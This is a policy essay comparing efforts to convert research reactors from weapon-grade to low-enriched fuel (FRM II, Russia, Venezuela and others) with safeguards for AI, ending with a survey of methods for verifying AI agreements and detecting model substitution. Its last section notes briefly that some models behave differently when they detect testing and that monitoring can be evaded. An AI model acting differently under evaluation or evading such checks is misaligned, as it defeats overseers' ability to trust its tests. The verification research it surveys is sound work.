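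Pressure to convert could work only if producers had an alternative they could use. ANSTO and NTP had shown that isotopes could be produced commercially with LEU targets, so Congress could set a date and expect the other producers to follow. No one had comparable proof that high-performance reactors could run on LEU fuel, and a fixed date for ending fuel exports might have shut those reactors or sent their operators to another supplier.

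The deadline probably mattered as well. Under the Schumer Amendment, producers were supposed to switch when they could, but they had no deadline for becoming able to, and the two European companies did not begin developing LEU targets for 18 years. The 2012 Act set a deadline that the government could postpone only by publicly certifying a shortage. Because the European companies began their work before the Act, this is better evidence that a deadline helps companies finish a conversion than that it gets them to start.

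Medicare, other buyers, the US government and the producers themselves all helped pay for the lower yield and the new equipment, but the evidence does not show how much each payment mattered. NTP's unused capacity suggests that a small premium for the safer product was not enough while customers could still choose the cheaper one.

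## Case studies: reactors that converted and reactors that held out

Chile, Mexico and Libya converted their research reactors after other countries and the IAEA met requests that had little to do with neutron flux. Germany's FRM II still depends on weapon-grade fuel, almost 16 years after its licence's deadline for giving it up. Russia helped convert nearly every reactor it had supplied abroad, but only one of its own.

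The table compares the conversions by what the operator stood to lose, what it wanted, what others offered and what happened.

| Reactor | Possible loss | What the operator wanted | What others offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | Little performance | Fuel made in Chile | Help with building a fuel factory | Converted after ten years |
| Mexico | Little performance | An international agreement | The IAEA as intermediary | Converted |
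| Libya | Safety, if the new fuel was faulty | Outside checks on the fuel | A fuel expert, inspection equipment and training | Converted |
| Ghana and Nigeria | Little performance | A replacement core from China | New cores, and return of the old fuel to China | Converted by 2021 |
| Kyoto, Japan | Range of experiments | A fuel that kept the reactor's abilities | A new fuel developed by four countries | Converted in 2025 |

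### What Chile, Mexico and Libya asked for

All three conversions were technically straightforward. According to the National Academies, LEU fuel was readily available and would have little effect on the reactors' work.

Chile's government agreed to convert only if a Chilean factory made the new silicide fuel. The country had no such factory, so foreign partners helped build one, train its staff and qualify its fuel. The conversion took ten years. Buying from an established manufacturer would presumably have been faster, but Chile would then have depended on that manufacturer for later fuel. Supplier countries have used such dependence to press other operators to convert, so meeting Chile's condition also meant giving up some influence over the country.

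Mexico wanted to convert its reactor and send back its spent fuel, but under an international framework instead of a deal between two governments. The IAEA helped arrange the agreements, inspected fuel in France and Mexico, and acted as intermediary when fuel moved between Mexico and the United States.

Libya had decided to convert, but no research reactor had yet run on the LEU fuel that a Russian factory was making for it. An international expert and a Libyan colleague assessed quality control at the factory. At the reactor, a foreign team helped install an underwater inspection system, an endoscope for examining the surface of the fuel, and equipment that samples the cooling water along a fuel element to detect leaks. The team then trained local staff to use these tools, so Libya could check the fuel without relying on the manufacturer.

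These cases fit the adoption inequality only if the private cost includes more than lost performance. Chile was worried about control of its fuel supply, Mexico about how it dealt with other governments, and Libya about being the first to use a fuel. An AI developer might similarly refuse a safeguard that barely reduces performance because a rival controls it or because no independent party has tested it.

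The National Academies chose these cases as encouraging examples, so the cases cannot show how often such help works. A country that received a fuel factory and then refused to convert would not be on the list. Mexico and Libya also wanted to convert before the help arrived, so it probably removed obstacles rather than changing their minds.

### The same small reactor in five countries

China built nine Miniature Neutron Source Reactors, four for itself and one each for Pakistan, Iran, Ghana, Syria and Nigeria. Each produces about 30 kW from a core containing roughly 1 kg of HEU, and operators use them for teaching and analysing samples. A single core holds far too little uranium for a bomb, since the IAEA's planning figure for a state's first weapon is 25 kg of uranium-235.

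None of these countries had committed to reducing HEU use. In 2005 the American programme set up a project through the IAEA to find out whether the reactors could convert. It found that fuel enriched to about 12.5% would work and produced a general safety report that each operator could adapt to its own reactor.

*The Final Stretch* (Pomper, Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues, 2021) describes how the United States and China agreed in 2009 to work on converting these reactors. The United States would pay $1.7 million and build a test facility in China, where engineers could check and adjust each new core before shipping it. China would pay to convert the reactors it had supplied. China converted one of its own reactors in March 2016, and the reactors in Ghana and Nigeria followed. Nearly 2 kg of HEU went back to China.

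In 2021 the reactors in Iran, Pakistan and Syria were still using HEU. They have the same design and original supplier as the reactors that converted in Ghana and Nigeria, so a lack of suitable fuel cannot explain why they had not converted. Pomper and colleagues blame political problems in the three countries. Of these case studies, this comparison is the closest to a controlled one, but the five countries differ in too many ways for it to show which political difference mattered most.

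Even the successful part was slow. Getting from the IAEA project to the first conversion took 11 years, although the reactors were tiny and the operators had little performance to lose.

### Kyoto: a new fuel for a reactor with almost no power

Kyoto University has a critical assembly, a reactor that runs at almost zero power so that researchers can study how different arrangements of fuel behave. Neutron flux matters less for this work than being able to run a wide range of experiments, so the university needed an LEU fuel that would let it keep doing them.

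One of the assembly's three cores switched to ordinary silicide fuel in 2024, according to NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025). No existing fuel suited the other two, so the United States and Japan developed a uranium-molybdenum fuel for them. South Korea's atomic energy institute turned the alloy into powder. The French company Framatome mixed and pressed the powder, designed an aluminium casing for it, and made hundreds of pieces.

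Kyoto and Argonne had begun studying the conversion in 2008, so it took about 17 years. The assembly stopped operating in 2021, and in December 2025 it still did not have the Japanese regulator's permission to restart. If the conversion was the main reason for the pause, the university gave up more than four years of experiments.

In return, the university's reactor gained a new use in testing high-assay LEU fuels. Companies developing power reactors need data on these fuels, and NNSA describes Kyoto's assembly as the most flexible facility of its kind for testing them. Before the conversion, engineers also expected the new fuel to make the assembly better at simulating ordinary power stations. Few high-performance reactors are likely to benefit from conversion in this way.

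Kyoto's success is also weak evidence that uranium-molybdenum will work in those reactors, because the fuel swells after many of its atoms have split, and very few split in a critical assembly.

### FRM II: a choice made before construction

The Technical University of Munich (TUM), which runs FRM II for the state of Bavaria, chose HEU when an LEU design was available. Argonne's proposal, which Hanan, Mo and colleagues (1996), in *An Alternative LEU Design for the FRM-II*, set out, used a silicide fuel that had already passed its tests. The two designs compared as follows:

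| | TUM's HEU design | Argonne's LEU design |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 MW | 32 MW |
| Neutron flux (per cm² per second) | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Fuel life | 50 days | 50 days |

The LEU reactor would have needed 60% more power to deliver the same flux. It would have produced more heat to remove and probably cost more, but the university's researchers would have had just as many neutrons. Bavaria had issued the first of the reactor's three licences in April 1996, and each licence would have made the design harder to change.

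Designers elsewhere accepted LEU. Schaper (2012) counted 17 new LEU-fuelled research reactors from the decades when FRM II was the exception. The international effort had evidently made HEU unusual in new reactors, but it could not stop a government that wanted to use the fuel.

The Bavarian government then set strict terms for any later conversion. According to Pomper and colleagues, any loss of performance had to be less than 5%, and the structure of the core could not change. No existing LEU fuel could meet both terms in a core designed around HEU. TUM's claim that it has no suitable fuel is therefore true, but TUM partly caused the problem. An AI company could end up in the same position if it built a product around a risky capability and only later looked for a safeguard that fits.

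### The 2010 deadline

Physics Today's *Neutron Source Revs Up with Bomb-Grade Fuel* (2003) reported that the finished reactor stood unused for about two years before getting permission to start. The licence of May 2003 allowed fuel enriched up to 93.2%. It also required the university to report annually on developing a fuel with no more than 50% enrichment, and to apply for permission in time to finish converting by 31 December 2010.

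Fuel enriched to 50% is still HEU, so even full compliance would have been only a partial conversion. The Bavarian ministry that issued the licence nevertheless wrote that using the existing fuel after 2010 would be "not acceptable" and pointed out that it could revoke the licence if the university missed the deadline. VGH München's *Verbandsklage auf atomaufsichtliches Einschreiten gegen Forschungsreaktor* (2024), a judgment by Bavaria's highest administrative court, quotes these passages.

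Bavaria and the federal government signed a separate agreement with the same conversion deadline. They added in its preamble that the reactor's users should suffer no significant loss of performance. They could meet both aims only if a dense new fuel arrived on time, but the leading candidate failed its irradiation tests soon afterwards. The governments then postponed the deadline and kept the performance requirement.

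In October 2010 they postponed the conversion to the end of 2018. A later amendment set no conversion date. It required the university to help choose a fuel by 2023 and to aim to apply for a licence by the end of 2025, and it allowed the university to use HEU until the reactor converted. The court dates this amendment to December 2021, while BUND Naturschutz, a Bavarian environmental association, dates it to December 2020.

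### Why the courts let FRM II keep using HEU

In 2019 BUND Naturschutz asked the Bavarian environment ministry to stop the reactor from using fuel above 50% enrichment. The association argued that the university should have converted the reactor by the end of 2018, and that its operating licence would otherwise lapse. The ministry refused, and the association sued in 2020.

The Bavarian court dismissed the case in June 2024. The main part of the licence permits fuel enriched to between 89% and 93.2%, with no end date. The court treated the conversion requirement as a separate duty attached to the licence. Breaking such a duty can lead to enforcement or loss of the licence, but does not by itself make it illegal to operate the reactor. German nuclear law also forbids time limits on licences of this type, so the court concluded that the ministry could not have meant to set one.

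The court held that the 2010 date no longer had any legal effect. The ministry had rejected the association's request on the grounds that nobody could have met the date, because the fuel did not exist, and even that its predecessor had no legal basis for imposing the requirement. Bavaria was in an awkward position throughout because it owned the reactor, supervised its safety and would have to pay to convert it.

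Germany's highest administrative court refused to allow an appeal in July 2025. According to *Confirmed in last instance* (2025), a statement from MLZ, the research partnership based at FRM II, the university must still convert the reactor once a new fuel has been developed, qualified and put on the market. The operator's account, FRM II's *Facts on research and implication of the conversion*, describes the 2003 condition as if it had always depended on a suitable fuel being available, but the passages quoted in the judgment give the 2010 date without that proviso.

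The American Medical Isotopes Production Act put more pressure on producers because missing its deadline meant losing their supply of American HEU. The American export conditions under the Schumer Amendment had little effect on FRM II because its operators bought HEU from Russia, which did not require a promise to convert. The Grenoble reactor's operators had promised in 1998 to convert, but they suspended their efforts when Russian HEU became available.

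The German purchases may also have encouraged production of new HEU. Glaser and Podvig (2017), in *Production of new highly enriched uranium in Russia for the FRM-II*, found that since 2012 Russia had used its role as the reactor's supplier to justify making new weapon-grade uranium. An expert whom Pomper and colleagues interviewed suggested two other reasons, that Russia had spare enrichment capacity and that foreign customers could not use some of its old weapons material.

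Germany has also made international pledges to convert FRM II. In a legal opinion on the operator's website, Raetzke points out that the pledges never set a date and are not legally binding, although the German authorities and the university act on them in practice.

### FRM II in 2026

Conversion has become much more realistic since November 2022, when calculations showed that FRM II could run on LEU, not just on fuel enriched to 50%. The university chose monolithic uranium-molybdenum fuel in 2023. Its operators expect the flux, averaged over all the reactor's instruments, to fall by no more than 10%. That exceeds Bavaria's earlier limit of 5%, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

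TUM's *Important fuel test for FRM II successful* (2025) reports that the fuel passed a first test under the conditions it would face in Munich, with two plates surviving two cycles in Belgium's BR2 reactor. The university has since applied for a licence to convert FRM II.

In November 2026 Framatome announced that it had made the first two plates at their final dimensions. They contain depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium, and Framatome does not intend to use them in the reactor. They show that the factory can make the right shape, but not how the finished fuel will perform. The next step is a test assembly with LEU plates, which World Nuclear News reports is due to be irradiated in 2028.

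FRM II's operator allows about a year for irradiation and cooling, then one to two years for examining the plates. Final results therefore seem unlikely before 2030, and any further tests would delay them.

The university appears to bear little of the cost. The federal government and Bavaria jointly fund most of the scientific work, which the operator puts in the low tens of millions of euros, and Bavaria pays for carrying out the conversion. In January 2025 the European Union joined the two governments in a €12.8 million funding package, according to TUM's *Research on conversion of FRM II can continue* (2025).

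Meanwhile, an outage has caused a more serious loss of neutrons. The reactor was out of service in August 2025 while engineers replaced a major component, and MLZ's *Merry Christmas and a happy new year* (2025) shows that it was still not supplying neutrons that December. A year without operation loses as many neutrons as ten years with 10% less flux. By that comparison the expected loss from conversion is modest, although a lower flux, unlike a temporary shutdown, reduces the reactor's best performance.

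### Russia: conversion abroad but not at home

The Soviet Union began reducing the enrichment of fuel for its reactors abroad in the 1980s, first to 36% and later to below 20%. Russia, the United States and the IAEA continued this work together. By 2016, all the reactors the Soviet Union had supplied outside its own territory had converted, and nearly all their highly enriched uranium had returned to Russia.

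The Soviet government would not convert reactors at home. It already had nuclear weapons, so it saw no proliferation risk in its own research reactors. Material could still be stolen from them, but Russian officials were confident that guards and fences could prevent theft. Conversion abroad made it harder for other countries to get weapons material, but converting its own reactors would have cost Russia money for a benefit it thought it already had.

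American support produced some progress. Under a 2010 agreement, the United States and Russia studied six Russian reactors, and Russia said it would convert them if this was "economically and technically justified". Pomper and colleagues report that conversion was feasible for all six. One, the Argus reactor in Moscow, converted in 2014. The other five were still using HEU in 2021, and their operators had no plans to convert them.

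The US and Russia suspended their cooperation agreement in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, and Russia ended it in October 2016. Physics World's *US unfazed by Russia ending reactor co-operation* quotes the Russian government's view that conversion "is not an end in itself" and that HEU sometimes works best, such as for making medical isotopes. The US Department of Energy expected the end of the agreement to have "no practical impact".

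The department was probably right, because Russia was already converting so little. William Tobey, who oversaw the American conversion programme from 2006 to 2009, wrote in the Belfer Center's *Fresh Thinking on Highly Enriched Uranium Research Reactor Conversions* that there was significant resistance in Russia even before relations worsened. The breakdown removed a source of money and a group of scientists who trusted one another, but it doesn't explain why Russia had given conversion a low priority.

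Some reactor operators had their own reasons to keep HEU. Pomper and colleagues cite a 2008 article which found that some Russian institutes considered an HEU-fuelled reactor prestigious, even if it was shut down. Such a reactor could also bring in more funding for staff and for protecting the nuclear material. Security funding may therefore have given some institutes a reason to keep their HEU.

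A few Russian reactors do face a technical obstacle to conversion. The SM-3 reactor in Dimitrovgrad would lose performance on LEU. Two neighbouring reactors could run on LEU, but they use partly spent fuel from SM-3, so they will keep using HEU for as long as SM-3 does. Russia planned to expand its sales of medical isotopes using these two reactors. The National Academies suggested that foreign customers could insist on isotopes made only with LEU, which would give Russia a commercial reason to convert.

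In 2021 Russia had 43 facilities using HEU, more than half the world total. About half a dozen had closed since 2016, but Russia had also begun operating PIK, a new high-flux reactor that runs on HEU. The National Academies' 2016 figure of 32 covered only operating civilian research reactors, so the higher 2021 figure does not mean HEU use grew.

Russia does not publish figures for its civilian HEU stocks, so its exact position in 2026 is hard to establish. Its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has made renewed cooperation with the United States less likely. Any further reduction will probably come mainly from closures, as it did before 2016. Dmitry Kovchegin, a Russian nuclear security expert, said in 2021 that apart from international pressure, only the drive for economic efficiency offered a real chance of further reductions, because merging institutes could lead some of the smaller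 reactors to close.

### An American reactor that would use HEU

The United States has planned a new HEU-fuelled reactor, the Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment, to test a design for future power stations. It would run on uranium dissolved in molten salt and use over 600 kg of weapons-grade uranium, according to *U.S. Plan to Put Weapons-Grade Uranium in a Civilian Reactor Is Dangerous*, a Biden-era opinion article in Scientific American. That is about 600 times as much as was in each of the small reactors that Ghana and Nigeria converted. The government was to pay $90 million of the $113 million cost.

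The reactor uses fast neutrons, which are less likely than slow ones to split uranium-235, so its fuel must contain a larger share of that isotope than a power station's does. But the commercial version is supposed to run on LEU, and the critics conclude that the experiment could too if it were larger.

Critics accuse the U.S. government of a double standard. For decades American officials rejected other countries' arguments that HEU would make a reactor cheaper or smaller, and the critics expect those countries to stop listening. Three former NRC commissioners and three former assistant secretaries of state were among the experts who asked the Department of Energy to suspend the project until it had an LEU design.

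The department replied, as its critic quotes it, that HEU would "keep the size of the experimental reactor small" and reduce radioactive waste. It accepted that LEU would be "fully consistent" with American policy, which is to avoid weapons-usable material in new civil reactors "unless that use supports vital U.S. national purposes". This exception could cover almost any project a government considers important. The argument about size is much like the case for FRM II's compact core, which Argonne had tried to replace with a more powerful LEU design.

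Some evidence supports the critics' prediction, since Russia used the German reactor to justify making more HEU. But FRM II did not stop conversions. The American programme converted 30 more reactors between 2004 and 2016, while FRM II was starting up and running on HEU. An exception by the country that leads the effort might do more damage, but nobody has yet shown that such an exception has led another operator to refuse to convert.

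The project was still going ahead in June 2025, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation via HEU Minimization* (2025), the abstract of a conference paper that criticizes it. The paper also objects to the planned supply of HEU-fuelled submarines to Australia, so critics now see the double standard as extending beyond one experiment.

### Technical and political holdouts

A technical holdout has no suitable LEU fuel, while a political holdout has one, or could soon have one, and still declines to convert. The cases divide roughly as follows:

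| Holdout | Is there a suitable LEU fuel? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| FRM II, Germany | Not yet qualified | Technical, after a political choice of design |
| SM-3, Russia | Not without a loss of performance | Technical |
| Five other Russian reactors in the joint study | Available or close to it | Low priority, with some prestige |
| Small reactors in Iran, Pakistan and Syria | Yes | Political relations |
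| General Electric's test reactor, California | Yes | A legal dispute |

General Electric's reactor had political support and could have used an existing fuel, but the company was in a legal dispute with the Department of Energy. Until shortly before 2016, the conversion programme could not pay the operators even to discuss a plan. Better fuel or a larger subsidy would not have helped while the dispute lasted.

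Distrust and national status can also keep HEU in a country that hardly needs it as fuel. Belarus had two critical assemblies that could run on either HEU or LEU. It sent several batches of HEU to Russia, then stopped in 2011 in retaliation for American and European sanctions. South Africa had converted its reactor but kept a stock of HEU it had made itself. President Obama offered 350 kg of LEU and help for the country's isotope industry if President Zuma would give up the spent HEU fuel, but Zuma refused. Pomper and colleagues found that South Africa valued the stock as a symbol of sovereignty and as a bargaining chip in talks on nuclear disarmament.

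Outsiders cannot easily tell the two kinds of holdout apart, because an operator with political reasons can give technical ones. One expert told Pomper and colleagues that Russian operators had presented conversion as a technical problem and said it would limit their experiments. Pomper and colleagues doubt this. They point to a survey of 33 operators who had converted and say that a loss of flux is usually not a problem in practice. But the survey covers only operators who converted, and those who expected the largest losses are the least likely to have done so.

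All these case studies come from a skewed sample, because researchers write much more about reactors that converted against the odds or caused a long dispute than about those that changed fuel without trouble. The cases can show that an obstacle was real and that somebody overcame it, but not how common it is. They also cannot show what an operator would have done with a different offer. FRM II might have converted sooner if Russia had refused to supply it, or it might have shut down.

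A better test is whether an operator converts once a suitable fuel is ready. The operator of Poland's MARIA reactor did, but the operators of the five Russian reactors did not, even after the joint study found that the reactors could be converted. FRM II's operator will face this test in the 2030s if the fuel passes the remaining trials, and the operator's spending and licence application suggest that it will convert.

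Research can help when a reactor holds out for technical reasons, but a country with political objections may refuse even a generous offer because of who is making it. By 2016 Russia would no longer accept American money to convert its reactors, so a larger American subsidy would have made no difference. Mexico had a milder objection to dealing with one government alone, and it accepted much the same help once it came through the IAEA.

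## Inspection evidence: checking that the safer configuration is in use

A research reactor can count as converted while HEU is still in its core, and as shut down while HEU is still in storage. Confirming that the danger has gone therefore takes several checks by different bodies. Very few comparable checks exist for AI. Inspectors could start counting the chips in data centres almost immediately, but most proposed ways of confirming what those chips are running need years of research.

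### Who checks a reactor

The American programme counts a reactor as converted from its first LEU assembly, and it confirms shutdowns itself. The National Academies used a different rule for their 2016 list of reactors with HEU. They included idle reactors with licensed HEU on site but left out those whose HEU was no longer licensed. A reactor could therefore be removed from the list while its HEU was still in the building and could be stolen.

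The IAEA checks whether a country still has the nuclear material it has declared. An older article in the IAEA's Bulletin describes the routine at research reactors. Inspectors verify the whole inventory once a year and audit the operator's records. They also inspect the fresh fuel, the fuel in the core and the spent fuel, so that they would notice a loss in time to act. They make extra checks at larger reactors because these could be used to make plutonium secretly. Inspectors can do some of this work remotely, using an IAEA instrument that measures the flow of cooling water and the heat it carries away, and calculates from these how much plutonium the reactor has produced. They can then adjust how often they visit.

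IAEA inspection does not oblige a country to convert its reactors. A country can keep HEU under inspection for decades, and as long as all of it is accounted for, the inspectors have nothing to report. Preventing theft is the country's own responsibility. Inspection is still useful to a conversion programme because if a converted reactor began receiving HEU again, the country would have to declare it or hide it from inspectors who regularly examine the reactor's fuel.

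### Where inspection is voluntary

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have no such duty, but each has offered some civil sites for inspection, and the IAEA chooses among them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and the IAEA inspects only particular sites there.

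The treaty's inspections are meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, so exempting countries that already had them made some sense. But conversion is also meant to prevent theft, which can happen anywhere. The largest gap in inspections is Russia, which has many of the remaining HEU reactors. Since its agreement with the United States ended, outsiders have had little evidence besides Russian statements.

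An AI agreement with the same exemption would be much weaker, because most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China.

### Venezuela: 35 years from shutdown to removal

Venezuela's RV-1 research reactor, which had used uranium from the United States and Britain, stopped operating in 1991. The United States removed 54 spent fuel assemblies of American origin in October 1998 and two more in November 1999, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *HEU removed from Venezuela* (2026). The fuel containing British-supplied highly enriched uranium (HEU) stayed in Venezuela for another quarter of a century.

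The US Energy Secretary discussed removing Venezuela's research reactor fuel during a visit in February 2026. NNSA (2026) reported that American and Venezuelan specialists removed the last 13.5 kg less than six weeks after their first site visit. They packed it into a cask and drove it 100 miles to a port, where a British ship collected it. It reached the United States in early May. World Nuclear News' *Joint effort sees research reactor fuel removed from Venezuela* reports that the IAEA kept the material under safeguards throughout.

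The physical work took weeks, so engineering can't explain most of the delay. The American take-back policy covered uranium of American origin, which fits what happened in the 1990s. NNSA presents the 2026 operation as part of a wider American plan for Venezuela, which suggests that the operation had depended on a change in relations between the two governments.

The amount of material removed reflects the danger more closely than a count of closed reactors, which would have recorded a success in 1991. NNSA says that it and its predecessors have removed or confirmed the disposal of more than 7,350 kg of HEU and plutonium since 1996.

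### The dispute over the 20% line

Three countries worked together to remove the last Venezuelan fuel, which was HEU enriched to "just above 20%". Conversion programmes encourage operators to use fuel that is barely less enriched, at 19.75% in most converted reactors.

The line between low-enriched uranium (LEU) and highly enriched uranium is older than the conversion programme. The US Atomic Energy Commission introduced it in 1954, according to the National Academies, and the IAEA adopted it later. In June 2024 the specialists Scott Kemp, Edwin Lyman, Mark Deinert, Richard Garwin and Frank von Hippel challenged it in the journal *Science*, arguing that HALEU, the upper part of the LEU range, could be used directly in a nuclear weapon. They were mainly concerned about new power reactors, which would need far more HALEU than research reactors do. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis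 Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024) reports their warning that HALEU should not become a standard reactor fuel until a government security review has set restrictions.

The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, objected in an open letter to the journal's editor. Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, replied in January 2025. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), she wrote that the type of reactor and the enrichment, quantity and form of the fuel were all important to the risk. She also said that NNSA was finalizing plans to commission a National Academies study. She thus conceded part of the critics' case, because if all four factors matter, enrichment alone can't determine how dangerous a fuel is.

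Even if the critics are right that LEU fuel is more dangerous than its classification implies, conversion would still be worthwhile because it makes the material much less attractive for weapons. The dispute matters more for what happens after conversion. If the critics are right, the spent fuel of converted reactors needs better protection, and there is a stronger case for taking it back.

With a single enrichment limit, an inspector can measure the fuel's enrichment and compare the result with the limit. Weighing four factors instead would take expert judgement, and operators could dispute every decision. The drawback of a single limit is that everyone tends to treat fuel just below it as safe.

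AI regulation has the same difficulty. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that this threshold is fixed, while the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. The threshold also doesn't account for abilities that a model gains after its main training, for example from using more computing power to answer each question. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that even perfect proof that a developer had stayed below a limit would not show that the limit reduced the danger.

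### What inspectors could check, and how soon

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to verify an international agreement on AI. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered how to locate AI chips, confirm that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirm that a test of a model is genuine. They concluded that the vast majority of the methods were not ready, but that physical access could often make up for missing technology. Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware methods and found that those most needed for a treaty were the least mature.

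The table combines these assessments with those of Baker and colleagues.

| What an inspector wants to know | Main methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| How many AI chips are at a declared site | Visits, counting, cameras | Could start almost immediately |
| Where a particular chip is | Timing signals between the chip and trusted servers | Near-term |
| Whether a large training run is under way | Cloud providers' records, power use | Rough checks possible now |
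| Whether a training run matches what the developer declared | Re-running samples, meters built into chips | Needs research |
| Whether the tested model is the deployed one | Security features built into chips | Needs research to withstand a hostile state |
| Whether staff know of a violation | Whistleblower programmes, interviews | Ready, but of uncertain effect |

Chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Governments already have a reason to track them, since by one estimate smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025 despite American export controls. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise about a study of chip tracking by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The study compared five kinds of location check, and only physical inspections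 and signal timing met all its standards for accuracy, security and repeated use. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any of the study's more than 10 million simulated scenarios. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that such export checks could serve as a trial for broader AI agreements.

IAEA accounting starts from a country's declaration of its nuclear material, and an AI inspectorate would need a similar starting inventory. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only 15% of them (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments could probably find many more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the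 search for hidden data centres to be the first part of an agreement to fail if dangerous systems come to need less computing, because a small site looks much like any other building. Checks on chips already under supervision would be less affected.

Finding out what a chip is doing is harder. Software can tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but Ansari notes that this result comes from cooperative data centres. Nobody has systematically tested the method on an operator who wants to mislead the inspector. Meters built into chips might be more reliable. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. An agreement that depended on them therefore could not work fully for about five and a half to eight years.

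*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a quicker route that works with existing data centres. Devices on the network would record the traffic between chips. Each side would then re-run some of the declared work on computers it trusts, and the two sides would compare the results. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlines a similar arrangement, with special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified.

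Engineers have begun to build parts of such systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes a pilot on a single rack of chips. Lucid Computing reports in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* that it is fitting its equipment to two servers with eight chips each, to confirm where the computing takes place, what it is for and which model is loaded. A government-funded team will control the attempts to break the system and, according to Amodo, publishes its failures as well as its successes. That should make the results more credible than a company's own tests. But Baker and colleagues have in mind agreements covering thousands of chips running for months, and success with 16 chips would be weak evidence of the cost or reliability of checking so many.

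If inspectors can't establish what a data centre is doing, they can ask for it to be switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the last resort, because it is much easier to confirm that a site has no power than that it is running only permitted work. Similarly, a reactor's shutdown is easier to confirm than its full conversion. In both cases, the chips or nuclear material are still there after the shutdown.

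### Is the model being served the one that passed the test?

A safety test of an AI model is useful only if the developer then deploys the same model. Commercial providers can save money by quietly running a cheaper model than the one they advertise, and there is some evidence that the models they run do not always match the advertised ones. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues tested 31 services offering Llama, a family of open-weight models, and found that the outputs of 11 did not statistically match those of the original.

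The 11 providers may not have been cheating. An honest provider may add its own standing instructions or make the model's choice of words more or less random, usually without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that an audit can mistake such changes for a substitution. The comparison also requires a reference copy of the model. Anyone can download and run Llama, but for a private model, a regulator would need the developer to supply the copy.

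*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found no software method that lets users reliably confirm which model they are getting if the provider is determined to deceive them. Many stronger checks need access that hosted services don't give their customers, according to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026).

The most promising alternative is a secure area inside the chip, which runs only approved code and can issue a signed statement of what it is running. An inspector could use it to confirm that the tested and deployed models are identical without seeing either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects simple versions soon but doubts that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state (*Summary*, 2026). According to Ansari, the versions on AI chips did not yet work across several chips at once, while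 leading developers train their models on hundreds or thousands.

### Outside testing today

Most existing checks on AI developers depend on their cooperation. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has no legal right to test models before release and does so by agreement with the companies that make them. Ansari found that the British, European and former American rules all relied on developers' own figures for the computing they used, with no independent technical means of checking them.

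California's frontier AI law, SB 53, goes a little further. Under it, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies can verify their claims. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this as a way to gather evidence for later rules. Some bills in the US Congress would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Independent auditing is only "beginning to emerge", according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers.

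Even with better access, evaluators would not yet know how to measure much of what they want to know. An IAEA inspector takes a physical measurement that any trained expert can repeat, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no equivalent for AI that can detect a harmful outcome before it happens. MIRI thinks AI abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' capacity to test them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, calls for more research and testing before the two countries settle on particular arrangements.

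### Why a software setting is harder to check than fuel

A reactor operator who wanted to go back to HEU would need a willing supplier, a licence, a guarded shipment and a shutdown to reload the core. Each step takes time and leaves records, so inspectors who visit a few times a year have a good chance of noticing the change. An AI developer can relax a safeguard in moments without changing chips or moving to another building. Inspectors can establish which safeguards were on the day they visited, but they would need continuous monitoring to show that the safeguards stayed on. This matters because, in the race models, developers will hold back only if they can quickly find out that a rival has stopped doing so.

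A model can also be copied. When the last HEU left Venezuela, the country had none, but a developer that hands over or deletes a model's parameters may have another copy elsewhere, and no inspector can prove that it doesn't. AI therefore has no real counterpart to HEU take-back. The nearest substitute that Scher and Thiergart offer is to never let the parameters leave a secure data centre and to monitor that centre closely.

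Testing an AI model gives weaker evidence about everyday use than measuring reactor fuel does, because fuel has the same enrichment whether or not an inspector is present. A developer could run a model with stricter safeguards during a test than in normal use, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

Inspection may also be more of a burden for an AI developer than for a reactor operator. An inspector can measure a fuel assembly without learning the results of the reactor's experiments, but checking a model could expose the parameters and training data that make it valuable. Lucid and Amodo both try to avoid this by agreeing in advance on a few facts to verify and keeping everything else hidden. If that fails, the fear of losing secrets gives developers another reason not to adopt the safer configuration, even if they don't mind the loss of performance.

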